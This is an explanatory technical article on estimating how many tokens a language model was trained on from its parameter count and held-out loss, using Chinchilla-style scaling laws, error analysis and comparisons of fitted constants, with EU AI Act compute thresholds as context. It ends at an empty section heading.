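# Estimating how many tokens a model was trained on when its parameter count is known

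## What is a model's training token count, and why do its weights not reveal it?

A language model is a program that predicts text using a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a developer sets these numbers by running the function on a very large body of text and correcting its errors. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks, about four letters each in ordinary English. N is the number of parameters, and D, the training token count, is the number of tokens the model processed during training.

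Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads the files can count the parameters, N. Only some developers state the training token count, D, in a technical report. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, needed D for Qwen3.8, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and MiniCPM5-2B, and found that none of the three developers had disclosed it. For Qwen3.8 they used the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba had reported for an earlier generation, Qwen3, but only as a rough scale.

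Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training. At every position in a text the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an algorithm called the optimizer then shifts all the weights slightly, so that the token which really came next would have had a higher probability. The measure of error is the loss, the average over n tokens of the negative logarithm of that probability:

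L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(actual token | the tokens before it)

Loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was e⁻², or about 13.5%. Held-out loss is the same quantity on text that the developer kept out of training. It falls slowly as D grows. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained a 778-million-parameter model on 12.5 tokens per parameter and reached a held-out loss of 2.205. With eight times as much text, the loss was 2.045.

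The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step. Huang and colleagues used a common schedule, in which the rate rises briefly, stays level, and then shrinks over the last 20% of the run. That final shrinking is called learning-rate decay. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For five of them, the team instead held the rate constant to the end of pretraining and then averaged the last few checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning on example conversations and tasks turns it into the assistant that most people use.

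### Why the files contain N but not D

A weight file is a list of arrays, each with a fixed shape. Multiplying the dimensions of each array and adding the results gives the parameter count. In Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, the table that turns tokens into vectors has 248,320 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 1.27 billion parameters.

The developer chooses these shapes before the first training step. Each step then computes

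new weight = old weight − learning rate × update

and writes the result over the old value. Nothing accumulates except in the value itself, so an array takes up the same space after one step as after a million. Zhang and colleagues came across a neat illustration. Of the rows in the Qwen3.8 table, 243 are padding that no text can ever select, so training never gave them anything to learn. They sit in the file like any others and count towards N. Only their contents differ: their typical length as vectors is 0.23, against 0.93 for the rows of ordinary tokens.

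Moonshot AI's Kimi models are a larger example. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 1 trillion parameters and 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens. Moonshot then trained the K2 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens to make Kimi K2.5 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This roughly doubled the token count but left the parameter count at 1 trillion.

Training software keeps a step counter so that a run can resume after a crash, but developers usually release the weights without it. The counter alone would not give the token count, because developers choose different batch sizes. The number of tokens is the number of steps times the batch size times the sequence length. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) covers two Japanese models that each processed 6.3 trillion tokens in their first phase of training. One took 3 million steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, and the other took 1.5 million steps of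 about 4.2 million tokens each.

Only the values of the weights could therefore retain a trace of D. These values determine the model's loss on new text, how much rounding them harms the model, and the singular values of each matrix. Each of these might indicate how long training lasted, but how strongly is an open question. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) showed that one can use released weights to select a substitute training set that performs nearly as well as the original, but concluded that how much the weights of open models reveal about their training data remains unknown.

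### What counts as a training token

D is the number of tokens a model processes during training, including repeats. Developers often report the size of the text collection instead, which can be larger or smaller than D. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, notes that the collection behind Skywork-13B holds 6 trillion tokens, but the developer used only about half, so D is 3.2 trillion. OLMo 2 32B's D is larger than its collection because the model made 1.5 passes over the text to reach about 6 trillion tokens, according to the *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a public table of open models.

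A repeated token teaches the model less than a fresh one. Huang and colleagues fitted the loss of runs with up to four passes and found that, for a 134-million-parameter model, four passes over the same text lowered the loss as much as 3.0 to 3.9 passes' worth of fresh text. An estimate of D from the model's loss would therefore be up to a quarter too low for such a run, a small error compared with the differences that matter here.

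Developers also train in stages, following the main pretraining run with what many now call mid-training, in which the model still predicts the next token but on more carefully chosen text. These tokens belong in D because the task is the same and the amounts can be large. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3 was trained on 8 trillion tokens in the first stage and 3.2 trillion in the later ones. Its fine-tuning data came to 37.5 billion unique tokens, about 0.3% of the total. The K2 Team used up to 330 billion tokens for fine-tuning, about 2% of what its largest model had already processed. Leaving fine-tuning out of D therefore has little effect on accuracy.

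The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a training run of 12.5 trillion tokens with a tokenizer that packs several words into one token where it can. The same text would have come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared.

The parameter count N is also ambiguous, partly because model names can be imprecise. K2-Horizon 3.7B has 5.06 billion parameters in its files, because the name leaves out the tables that translate between tokens and vectors. The difference is much larger for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. K2-Horizon 36B-A4B has 100 experts in most layers and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that all tokens share, so an average expert trains on about 8% of the tokens. Developers quote both the total parameter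 count and the active count, meaning the parameters that work on any one token, and the ratio D/N depends heavily on which is used. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, or 21 tokens per total parameter and about 670 per active one. Here N is the total, which can be counted from the files, so for mixture-of-experts models the active ratio should be stated as well.

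### Tokens per parameter in released models

The usual reference point is a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models to find how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. The lowest loss came at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and a model at that ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refitted the study's results with three different ways of counting parameters, and the optimum stayed around 20 each time. The optimum does depend on the text, however, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two other collections.

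Hardly anyone trains small models at that ratio now. Chinchilla's optimum accounts for the cost of training but not the cost of use, which depends on the model's size and not on how long it trained. A company that expects to answer billions of requests does better with a smaller model trained on far more text. Such a model is called overtrained, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it has memorized its training text and got worse at everything else. Huang and colleagues saw no sign of that, as held-out loss kept falling through all four passes even where fresh text was scarcest. The standard example of an overtrained model is Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists it at 15 trillion training tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter.

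| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter (per active) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176B | 0.38T | 2 | Epoch AI |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70B | 1.4T | 20 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70B | 2T | 29 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7B | 2T | 286 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8B | 15T | 1,875 | *Agentic Large Language Models* |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 27B | 14T | 519 | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
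| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 32B | 36T | 1,125 | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Qwen3 0.6B (2025) | 0.6B | 36T | 60,000 | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1T (32B) | 15.5T | 15.5 (484) | Kimi Team |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 744B (40B) | 28.5T | 38 (713) | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284B (13B) | 32T | 113 (2,460) | DeepSeek-AI |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (2026) | 8.6B | 10.5T | 1,220 | *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* |
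| K2-Horizon 32B (2026) | 34.8B | 22T | 630 | K2 Team |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B (2026) | 5.1B | 22T | 4,350 | K2 Team |

(B is billion and T trillion. The K2-Horizon rows leave out mid-training, which would add a little under a tenth.)

Tokens per parameter vary partly because developers tend to train every size of model they make on the same text collection. All the Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the smallest has by far the highest ratio. Huang and colleagues checked 257 base models whose developers state both token and parameter counts. The median dense model (one without experts) had about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. The median mixture-of-experts model had 1,640 per active parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that tokens per active parameter grew 3.1-fold a year between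 2022 and August 2025.

These medians give a poor first guess at D for a model of known size. Among dense models of nearly the same size, Yi-34B (2023) trained on 91 tokens per parameter, Qwen2.5-32B (2024) on about 550, and Qwen3 32B on 1,125. Developers who don't disclose D may also train differently from those who do.

Published ratios can be mislabeled, so their units are worth checking. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists Llama 2 7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio, but 2 trillion tokens over 7 billion parameters is 286 tokens per parameter, which is about 14 times the recommended ratio.

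### What an unknown D leaves unknown

The main reason to want D is that it gives the amount of computation. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page sets out the arithmetic. To process one token, a dense model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N operations per token, and over a whole run

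C ≈ 6ND

For a mixture-of-experts model, N in this formula is the number of active parameters. The European Commission's worked example applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the result as 7.5 × 10²² operations.

Take a dense model with 8 billion parameters and no stated token count. If it is Chinchilla-optimal, it trained on 160 billion tokens, and

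C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²¹.

If it trained like Llama 3 8B, on 15 trillion, then

C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³.

The files would have the same size in both cases, and the computation differs by a factor of 94.

Some laws impose duties based on this number. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that, under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model above 10²³ operations is general-purpose and that one above 10²⁵ carries systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for it if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that the guidelines supply a substitute figure for companies that cannot find out or estimate the original. An 8-billion-parameter model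 reaches 10²³ operations at about 2.1 trillion tokens, or 260 per parameter, so an estimate of D accurate to within a factor of three would correctly show whether each of the two cases above exceeds that threshold.

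## How is a token count calculated from held-out loss?

Of two models with the same parameter count, the one that trained on more text usually has the lower held-out loss. If a formula gives the loss for any parameter count N and training token count D, then anyone who knows N and can measure the loss can solve the formula for D. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted such a formula, called a scaling law, to the final losses of their Chinchilla experiments:

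L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, A, B, α and β are positive constants, which the researchers adjusted until the formula matched the runs as closely as possible.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every next token. It is above zero because several different words could reasonably come next. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss that even the best possible model with N parameters would have after unlimited training. The data term, B/D^β, is the further loss from stopping after D tokens. For a model of fixed size, more training shrinks only the data term, so only this part of the loss gives information about D.

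Hoffmann and colleagues based the shape of the formula partly on theory. For simple two-layer networks, the size term should shrink as 1/N^0.5, and according to optimizer theory, the data term can shrink no faster than 1/D^0.5. Their fit gave slower rates for both, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They also assumed that the data term does not depend on N, so the same extra text lowers the loss of a small model and a large one equally. The method depends on this assumption because it uses one B and one β for models of every size.

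To get D, subtract the first two terms from the measured loss, which leaves the data term, and then undo the power:

D = (B / (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

### Measuring the loss in the right units

The loss has to come from the base model, because fine-tuning changes how a model predicts ordinary text. It also has to be in the same units as the reference curve, meaning the fitted law against which one compares the unknown model. Loss per token depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer with long tokens leaves the model fewer predictions to make, but each one is harder. The total loss over a whole text depends much less on how the tokenizer cuts it up, so the usual remedy is to divide that total by the number of bytes in the text:

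bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

If the reference curve is in nats per token, one divides the total by the number of tokens that the reference tokenizer makes from the same text:

converted loss = L × (tokens from the model's tokenizer) / (tokens from the reference tokenizer)

Small differences between tokenizers matter. At a loss of about 2 nats, a tokenizer that produces 1% more tokens than the reference tokenizer makes the loss per token about 0.02 nats too low. Motif 3's tokenizer has multi-word tokens, which would raise the unconverted loss per token by about 0.4 nats.

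The evaluation text matters at least as much. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to the training loss, reasoning that a model on its first pass through a collection has not yet seen the next batch. Their constants therefore describe MassiveText, DeepMind's mixture of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia. The same model can have a very different loss on other text. Chinchilla scored 0.337 bits per byte on code from GitHub, 0.559 on biomedical abstracts, 0.667 on web pages and 1.111 on mathematics problems. By comparison, the two models in the example below differ by only about 0.05 bits per byte, assuming four bytes per token.

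The held-out text must also be absent from the training data, because leakage lowers the loss and makes the estimate of D too high. Leakage becomes more likely as D grows. Hoffmann and colleagues warned about this when they compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include the test passages.

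Text written after the model's release avoids leakage, but no published curve will cover it. An evaluator can instead measure open models with known token counts on the same text. Liu and Gore (2026) did something close to this in *Neural Scaling Universality* with Pythia, a set of eight open models with checkpoints from throughout training. They measured 13 checkpoints of each model on about 2 million tokens from FineWeb, a web collection separate from Pythia's training data, and fitted their own constants to the results.

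### How an error in the loss becomes an error in D

Write T for the data term, so that T = L − E − A/N^α = B/D^β. Taking logarithms gives

ln D = (ln B − ln T) / β

A small error dL in the loss changes T by the same amount, because the other two terms stay fixed. Differentiating then gives

d(ln D) = −dL / (β·T) = −dL / (β·B·D^−β)

Because of the minus sign, a loss measured too high gives a token count that is too low. The error is in the logarithm of D, so it multiplies the estimate by a factor. Errors in E or in the size term also multiply the estimate, since the calculation subtracts both terms from the loss.

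The denominator contains the data term, which shrinks towards zero as training goes on, so the same error in the loss causes a larger error in the estimate for a model that trained for longer. With β around 0.37, each tenfold increase in D makes d(ln D) about 2.3 times larger.

### A model with 8 billion parameters

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the law after they found that the original constants matched the data poorly. One cause was that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Working from a published chart, they recovered the losses of 240 of the runs and obtained

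L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

These constants put the best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to what DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Laws fitted to other data have different constants, so the losses below are illustrations, not predictions for any particular model.

For N = 8 billion, the size term is 482.01/(8 × 10⁹)^0.3478 = 0.1733 nats. Adding E gives 1.9905, the lowest loss a model of this size could reach on this curve. The table adds the data term for three token counts. The first is Chinchilla-optimal and the last matches Llama 3 8B. The last two columns give the D calculated from a loss measured 0.02 nats too high or too low.

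| True D | Tokens per parameter | Data term (nats) | Loss (nats) | D if loss reads 0.02 too high | D if loss reads 0.02 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion | 20 | 0.166 | 2.157 | 117 billion | 227 billion |
| 2 trillion | 250 | 0.066 | 2.056 | 0.97 trillion | 5.4 trillion |
| 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.032 | 2.022 | 3.9 trillion | 233 trillion |

An error of 0.02 nats, about 1% of the loss, changes the estimate for the first model by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. For the last model, the same error makes the estimate 3.8 times too low or 15.5 times too high. The error formula gives a factor of 1.39 for the first model and 5.6 for the last. It is inaccurate for the last model because it holds only for errors that are small compared with the data term, which is just 0.032 nats for that model. If the last model's measured loss were 0.032 nats too low, the calculated data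 term would be zero and no finite D would fit.

Errors of this size are easy to make. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of E alone at 0.03 nats, about as large as the whole data term at 15 trillion tokens. The parameter count can also be a source of error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* compares three ways of counting Chinchilla's parameters, and the results differ by up to 15.2%. An error of that size in N changes the size term by about 0.008 nats, which changes the token estimate by about 15% at 160 billion tokens and by a factor of about 2 at 15 trillion.

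The method therefore gives little information about how heavily a model was overtrained. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* lists Google's Gemma-7B at 6 trillion tokens. On this curve, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens has a loss only 0.013 nats higher than one trained on 15 trillion, so an error of 0.02 nats in the loss would hide the difference.

Separating the first and last rows is much easier, because their losses are 0.135 nats apart. The loss halfway between them corresponds to about 660 billion tokens, or 83 per parameter. Calling any model above that ratio overtrained classifies both rows correctly as long as the combined error stays below 0.067 nats, or about 3% of the loss. The European Commission's threshold of 10²³ operations leaves less room for error. An 8-billion-parameter model reaches it at 2.1 trillion tokens, where the data term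 is 0.065, so a loss only 0.033 nats too high would put the last model below the threshold.

The margin also shrinks as models get larger, so loss is a better guide to token count for small models than for large ones. At a fixed ratio, a larger model has trained on more tokens, so its data term is smaller. At the same two ratios, the gap would be 0.31 nats for an 800-million-parameter model and only 0.06 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

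### Does the law hold for overtrained models?

Hoffmann and colleagues trained on at most about 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the amount in the last row. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested whether the law still holds well above 20 tokens per parameter. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the public text collections C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter.

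They assumed that α and β are equal, as Hoffmann's results roughly suggest, and rewrote the law in terms of the computation C = 6ND and the ratio M = D/N:

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η)·C^−η, where η = α/2

In this version the exponent on C is the same for every M. If the law is right, plotting L − E against computation on logarithmic axes should give parallel lines, one for each M. Gadre and colleagues found that the lines were nearly parallel from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter, but models trained at 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend.

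In a harder test, Gadre and colleagues fitted the constants to five small runs and used them to predict the loss of larger models. Four of the small runs used 20 tokens per parameter and one used 320, and the largest of the five models had 411 million parameters. The predicted loss on C4 text was within 0.7% of the measured loss for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion RedPajama tokens, or 640 per parameter. Training that model took 300 times as much computation as the five small runs together. The prediction was equally close for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

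The 0.7% error in loss can be converted into an error in D. Their published constants give the 1.4-billion-parameter model a loss of about 2.5 nats, of which the data term is about 0.16, and β is 0.27. An error of 0.7% is about 0.018 nats, so inverting the law would give a token count within a factor of about 1.5 of the truth. This is good evidence that the method can work on an overtrained model, but the case was favorable because the researchers had trained every model themselves with one tokenizer and much the same recipe. The data term was also large for such a high ratio of tokens to parameters, because it depends only on D, and 900 billion tokens is far fewer than the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3 8B.

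In the same paper, Gadre and colleagues also tested the 1.4-billion-parameter model on RedPajama text, the same kind of text it had trained on, and the prediction was off by 15.4%. The model did better than the law predicted, and they suspect that long training had exposed it to near-duplicates of the test passages. At a loss of 2 nats, an error that large is about 0.3 nats, roughly ten times the data term in the last row of the table, so an evaluator would have found no D that fits.

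They also trained models on C4, a dataset filtered for English, and tested them on other kinds of text. The errors were often large on programming languages and on the Penn Tree Bank, which is full of placeholder symbols for rare words. The law held up on German, with a largest error of 7.6%. They reasonably call that reliable for planning a training run, but it is more than twice the 3% allowed in the 8-billion-parameter example.

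A scaling law can predict the total loss correctly but divide it wrongly among the three terms, which is a problem because estimating D requires the data term by itself. The constants of Gadre and colleagues imply that the best ratio is 3.4 tokens per parameter on C4, 7.4 on RedPajama and 5.9 on RefinedWeb. Yet in their own runs, 5 tokens per parameter was too few, and ratios from 10 to 80 all gave models close to the best. They attribute the mismatch to fitting the law only to runs with 20 or more tokens per parameter. A fit that gets this ratio wrong has probably also separated the size term from the data term incorrectly.

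Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, tested higher ratios of tokens to parameters. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on up to 1,000. The loss never stopped falling; if it had gone flat, it could not be used to estimate D. As in the earlier study, lines of loss against computation were nearly parallel from 20 tokens per parameter up to 500.

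However, the loss fell more slowly than the law predicts. Sardana and colleagues fitted the law first to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, then added runs with higher ratios, and the curve became flatter as they did. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the predicted drop in loss between 160 billion and 15 trillion tokens shrank from roughly 0.4 nats to 0.2. A curve fitted only at ordinary ratios therefore predicts too low a loss for a heavily overtrained model, and inverting it gives a token count that is too low. No version of the curve fitted the 150-million-parameter model well at very high ratios. They concluded that the formula is not flexible enough to describe small and large models at once, which casts doubt on the assumption that the data term is the same for every N.

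Later work has found deviations in both directions. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* reports that the same law closely fit data from 64 small runs on a mixture of speech and text.

The researchers then trained four final models on about 500 billion tokens each, which was 940 times the optimal amount for the smallest. All four reached a lower loss than the law predicted, so inverting it would have overestimated their token counts. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that the exponents may improve at larger scale, or that the true E may be lower than the estimate from the small runs. With the fitted constants, the data term is only about 0.035 nats at 500 billion tokens, so a small error in E would be enough to leave no finite answer.

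*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports a much smaller deviation in the opposite direction. It studies models grown from smaller ones that had already trained for a long time. For a model grown from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, the loss curve bent slightly above the law at up to 200 tokens per parameter. Adding a constant that lets the curve level off roughly halved the mean squared error in that range.

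Liu and Gore question what the data term measures. They argue that the loss falls as the cube root of the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. The checkpoints of all eight Pythia models followed this pattern, including the smallest, which trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter. When Liu and Gore let the exponent vary for four of the models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37, close to the β of Besiroglu and colleagues.

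The sum of the learning rates is proportional to D only if the training runs used similar schedules and batch sizes. Liu and Gore note that developers often raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Under that rule, a developer who used batches four times as large would double the learning rate and need twice as many tokens to reach the same sum. An evaluator who used the original curve to convert the loss to a token count would report half the true number.

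## How much do the reference curves themselves disagree?

The inversion treats E, A, B, α and β as known, but researchers estimate them from a few dozen or a few hundred training runs, and quite different sets of constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. The choice among these sets has little effect on the predicted loss of a planned model with a typical ratio of tokens to parameters. It affects an estimate of D much more, because D is inferred from the small data term alone.

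### Three fits to the Chinchilla runs

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla losses from a chart that shows each run as a colored dot. The dot's position gives the parameter count and the training computation, and its color gives the loss. They read the position and color of every dot from the chart's vector file and matched the colors against the printed scale. That scale has only 256 shades for losses from 2 to 5, so each recovered loss is accurate to about 0.01 nats.

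Fitting the same formula to these points gave E = 1.817, against 1.693 in the original, and β = 0.366, against 0.285. The standard errors are 0.03 and 0.02, so each estimate is about four standard errors from the original. The other three constants did not differ significantly, though this is a weak test for B, whose standard error of 1,293 is more than half its value of 2,085. The original fit stopped too early because the optimizer averaged the errors of the runs instead of summing them. The same mistake made the published error bars so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 runs.

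The table gives the token counts obtained by inverting the losses of the 8-billion-parameter example with three sets of constants. The losses come from the 240-run fit, so its constants return the true token counts. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Constants | E | β | E + size term | D from loss 2.157 (true: 160 billion) | D from loss 2.056 (true: 2 trillion) | D from loss 2.022 (true: 15 trillion) |
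|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.817 (0.03) | 0.366 (0.02) | 1.991 | 160 billion | 2 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.285 | 1.871 | 121 billion | 0.55 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 245 runs | 1.89 (0.044) | 0.452 (0.054) | 2.068 | about 245 billion | none | none |

With the Hoffmann constants, the estimate for the model trained on 15 trillion tokens is 1.1 trillion, 13 times too few. The estimate for the Chinchilla-optimal model is only a quarter too low. The lowest loss that an 8-billion-parameter model can reach is 0.12 nats lower on the Hoffmann curve, so the calculation gives a data term of 0.15 nats, compared with 0.03 in the 240-run fit. For the Chinchilla-optimal model, the data term is already 0.17 nats, and the slower decay of the Hoffmann data term cancels most of the difference.

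Even rounding the constants changes the estimates. The Hoffmann values in the table come from comments in the paper's source file, where Besiroglu and colleagues found β = 0.2849, but the published paper rounds it to 0.28. An evaluator who used the printed constants would get 1.6 trillion tokens for the most heavily trained model and 175 billion for the Chinchilla-optimal one.

The opposite mistake is worse. If the Hoffmann constants were the true ones and an evaluator used the 240-run fit, any 8-billion-parameter model trained on more than about 2.6 trillion tokens would have a loss below the lowest value on the evaluator's curve, so no value of D would fit.

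The disagreement does not depend on comparing a good fit with one known to be faulty. The 245-run fit uses the same formula and data as Besiroglu and colleagues' main fit, and its optimizer ran to the end. It differs only in keeping five runs that they left out, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. No developer would train a model this way on purpose, yet including these runs raises E by 0.07 and leaves no finite answer for two of the three models. It also raises the standard error of B to 61,650, about five times B itself. The implied best ratio changes much less, from around 20 tokens per parameter to 25.6, so a curve can look sound by that usual check and still give a very different D.

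Liu and Gore faced the same choice when they fitted their own law to the 245 points. They dropped ten runs because that number gave the smallest uncertainty. They also fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the floor and one coefficient each for data, width and depth. Fixing the exponents removes much of the freedom that lets E and β rise together, but the answer depends on those exponents being right.

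The coarse distinction between Chinchilla-optimal and much longer training is more reliable than the estimated number of tokens. All three fits place the Chinchilla-optimal model below the earlier example's dividing line of 83 tokens per parameter. The Hoffmann curve places the 15-trillion-token model above it, at about 140. On the 245-run curve, that model's loss is below the floor, which could be a sign of very long training, although leaked test text or a mistake in the units would look the same. However, the model's loss is only 0.017 nats below the Hoffmann curve's halfway point between the two cases (2.039 nats), compared with 0.067 when the evaluator has the right constants. The Hoffmann curve also puts the 2-trillion-token model at 69 tokens per parameter, on the wrong side of the line, when the true figure is 250.

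*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that at large enough budgets the formula puts the loss so close to E that every way of dividing the computation between parameters and tokens works equally well, so extrapolation no longer matters. That holds for someone planning a run, but someone evaluating an overtrained model needs the curve to be accurate in this flat region.

### Why runs at one ratio cannot separate the two terms

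The Chinchilla runs at least cover a wide range, from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. Other researchers have fitted scaling laws to models that all had the same ratio, or one of a few ratios. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* why such runs make it hard to separate the size term from the data term.

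If every run has D = kN for the same k, the law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

Both terms now depend on N alone. If α and β are equal, they merge into one:

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs then determine only the sum in parentheses, so any increase in A fits just as well if B falls to match. Real exponents differ a little, which in principle separates the terms, but a gap of 0.06 changes the ratio between them by only 18% across a 15-fold range of model sizes. Kricheli and colleagues proved that the problem grows with the inverse square of the gap. The 240-run fit has a gap of 0.018, so by this rule the problem would be about 11 times worse than with a gap of 0.06.

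Suppose both exponents are 0.35 and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has a loss 0.34 nats above E. One set of constants might attribute 0.17 nats to size and 0.17 to data, and another might attribute 0.25 to size and 0.09 to data. Both fit every run at 20 tokens per parameter exactly. At 1,875 tokens per parameter, the loss would fall by 0.135 nats under the even split but only 0.07 under the uneven one. If the loss really had fallen by 0.135 nats, an evaluator using the uneven split would conclude that no amount of data could explain it, because that split attributes only 0.09 nats to data.

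Kricheli and colleagues tested how the choice of training runs affects fitted scaling laws. They trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five text collections. One set of runs used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The second set combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text, from 10 to 276 million tokens, so the ratio varied freely. They fitted four scaling laws to each set and used them to predict the loss of the same held-out models. The second set gave the smaller error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, with an average error of 0.156 against 0.237 for the fixed-ratio set, although the fixed-ratio set looked better on the runs used for fitting.

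These comparisons are not fully independent, because they repeat the fits from 30 random starting points on the same training runs. Still, the varied design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations of law, text collection and number of passes. The models were tiny, and none in the varied design had more than about 55 tokens per parameter. In a preliminary test at 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, varied designs did better in only 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. Kricheli and colleagues also reanalyzed 984 runs from five public releases, where varied subsets did better just 47% of the time. They had an advantage only when their ratios were much more spread out than those of the competing subset, and that advantage disappeared in a larger sample of ten releases. The algebra for a single ratio is sound, but the size of the practical effect for models of a billion parameters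 or more is uncertain.

The algebra also gives a check that an evaluator can run on a published curve before borrowing it. At a fixed N, the data term is proportional to k^−β, so the useful quantity is how much k^−β varies among the training ratios:

κ ≈ (1 + mean of k^−2β)² / variance of k^−β

κ, the condition number, shows how unevenly the runs constrain A and B. At κ = 100, the uncertainty about how the loss divides between the two terms can be ten times the uncertainty about their combined effect. Kricheli and colleagues set 100 as the limit. Training half the runs at 20 tokens per parameter and half at 400 gives κ of about 82 when β is 0.28, and so passes. Using 20 and 100 gives about 208 and fails this quick version of the test.

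Of 24 published designs, 11 passed and 13 failed. Three of the failed designs trained every model at 100 tokens per parameter. Others covered too narrow a range, including those of Shukor and colleagues (2025), with 6 to 48 tokens per parameter, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), with 20 to 200, and Volkova and colleagues (2026), with 30 to 200. The design of Hu and colleagues (2024), who recommended 192 tokens per parameter based on runs with 10 to 60, also failed.

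The five small runs that Gadre and colleagues used to predict a much larger overtrained model are a borderline case. Their κ is 94 if the two ratios, 20 and 320, are weighted equally, and 108 if each run is weighted as it was in the fit. Sardana and colleagues, whose ratios range from 10 to 10,000, pass comfortably with a κ of 59.

Runs that pass the test can still yield wrong constants. The Chinchilla runs score 18, one of the better results, and all three fits in the table above come from them.

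### Equally good fits that disagree

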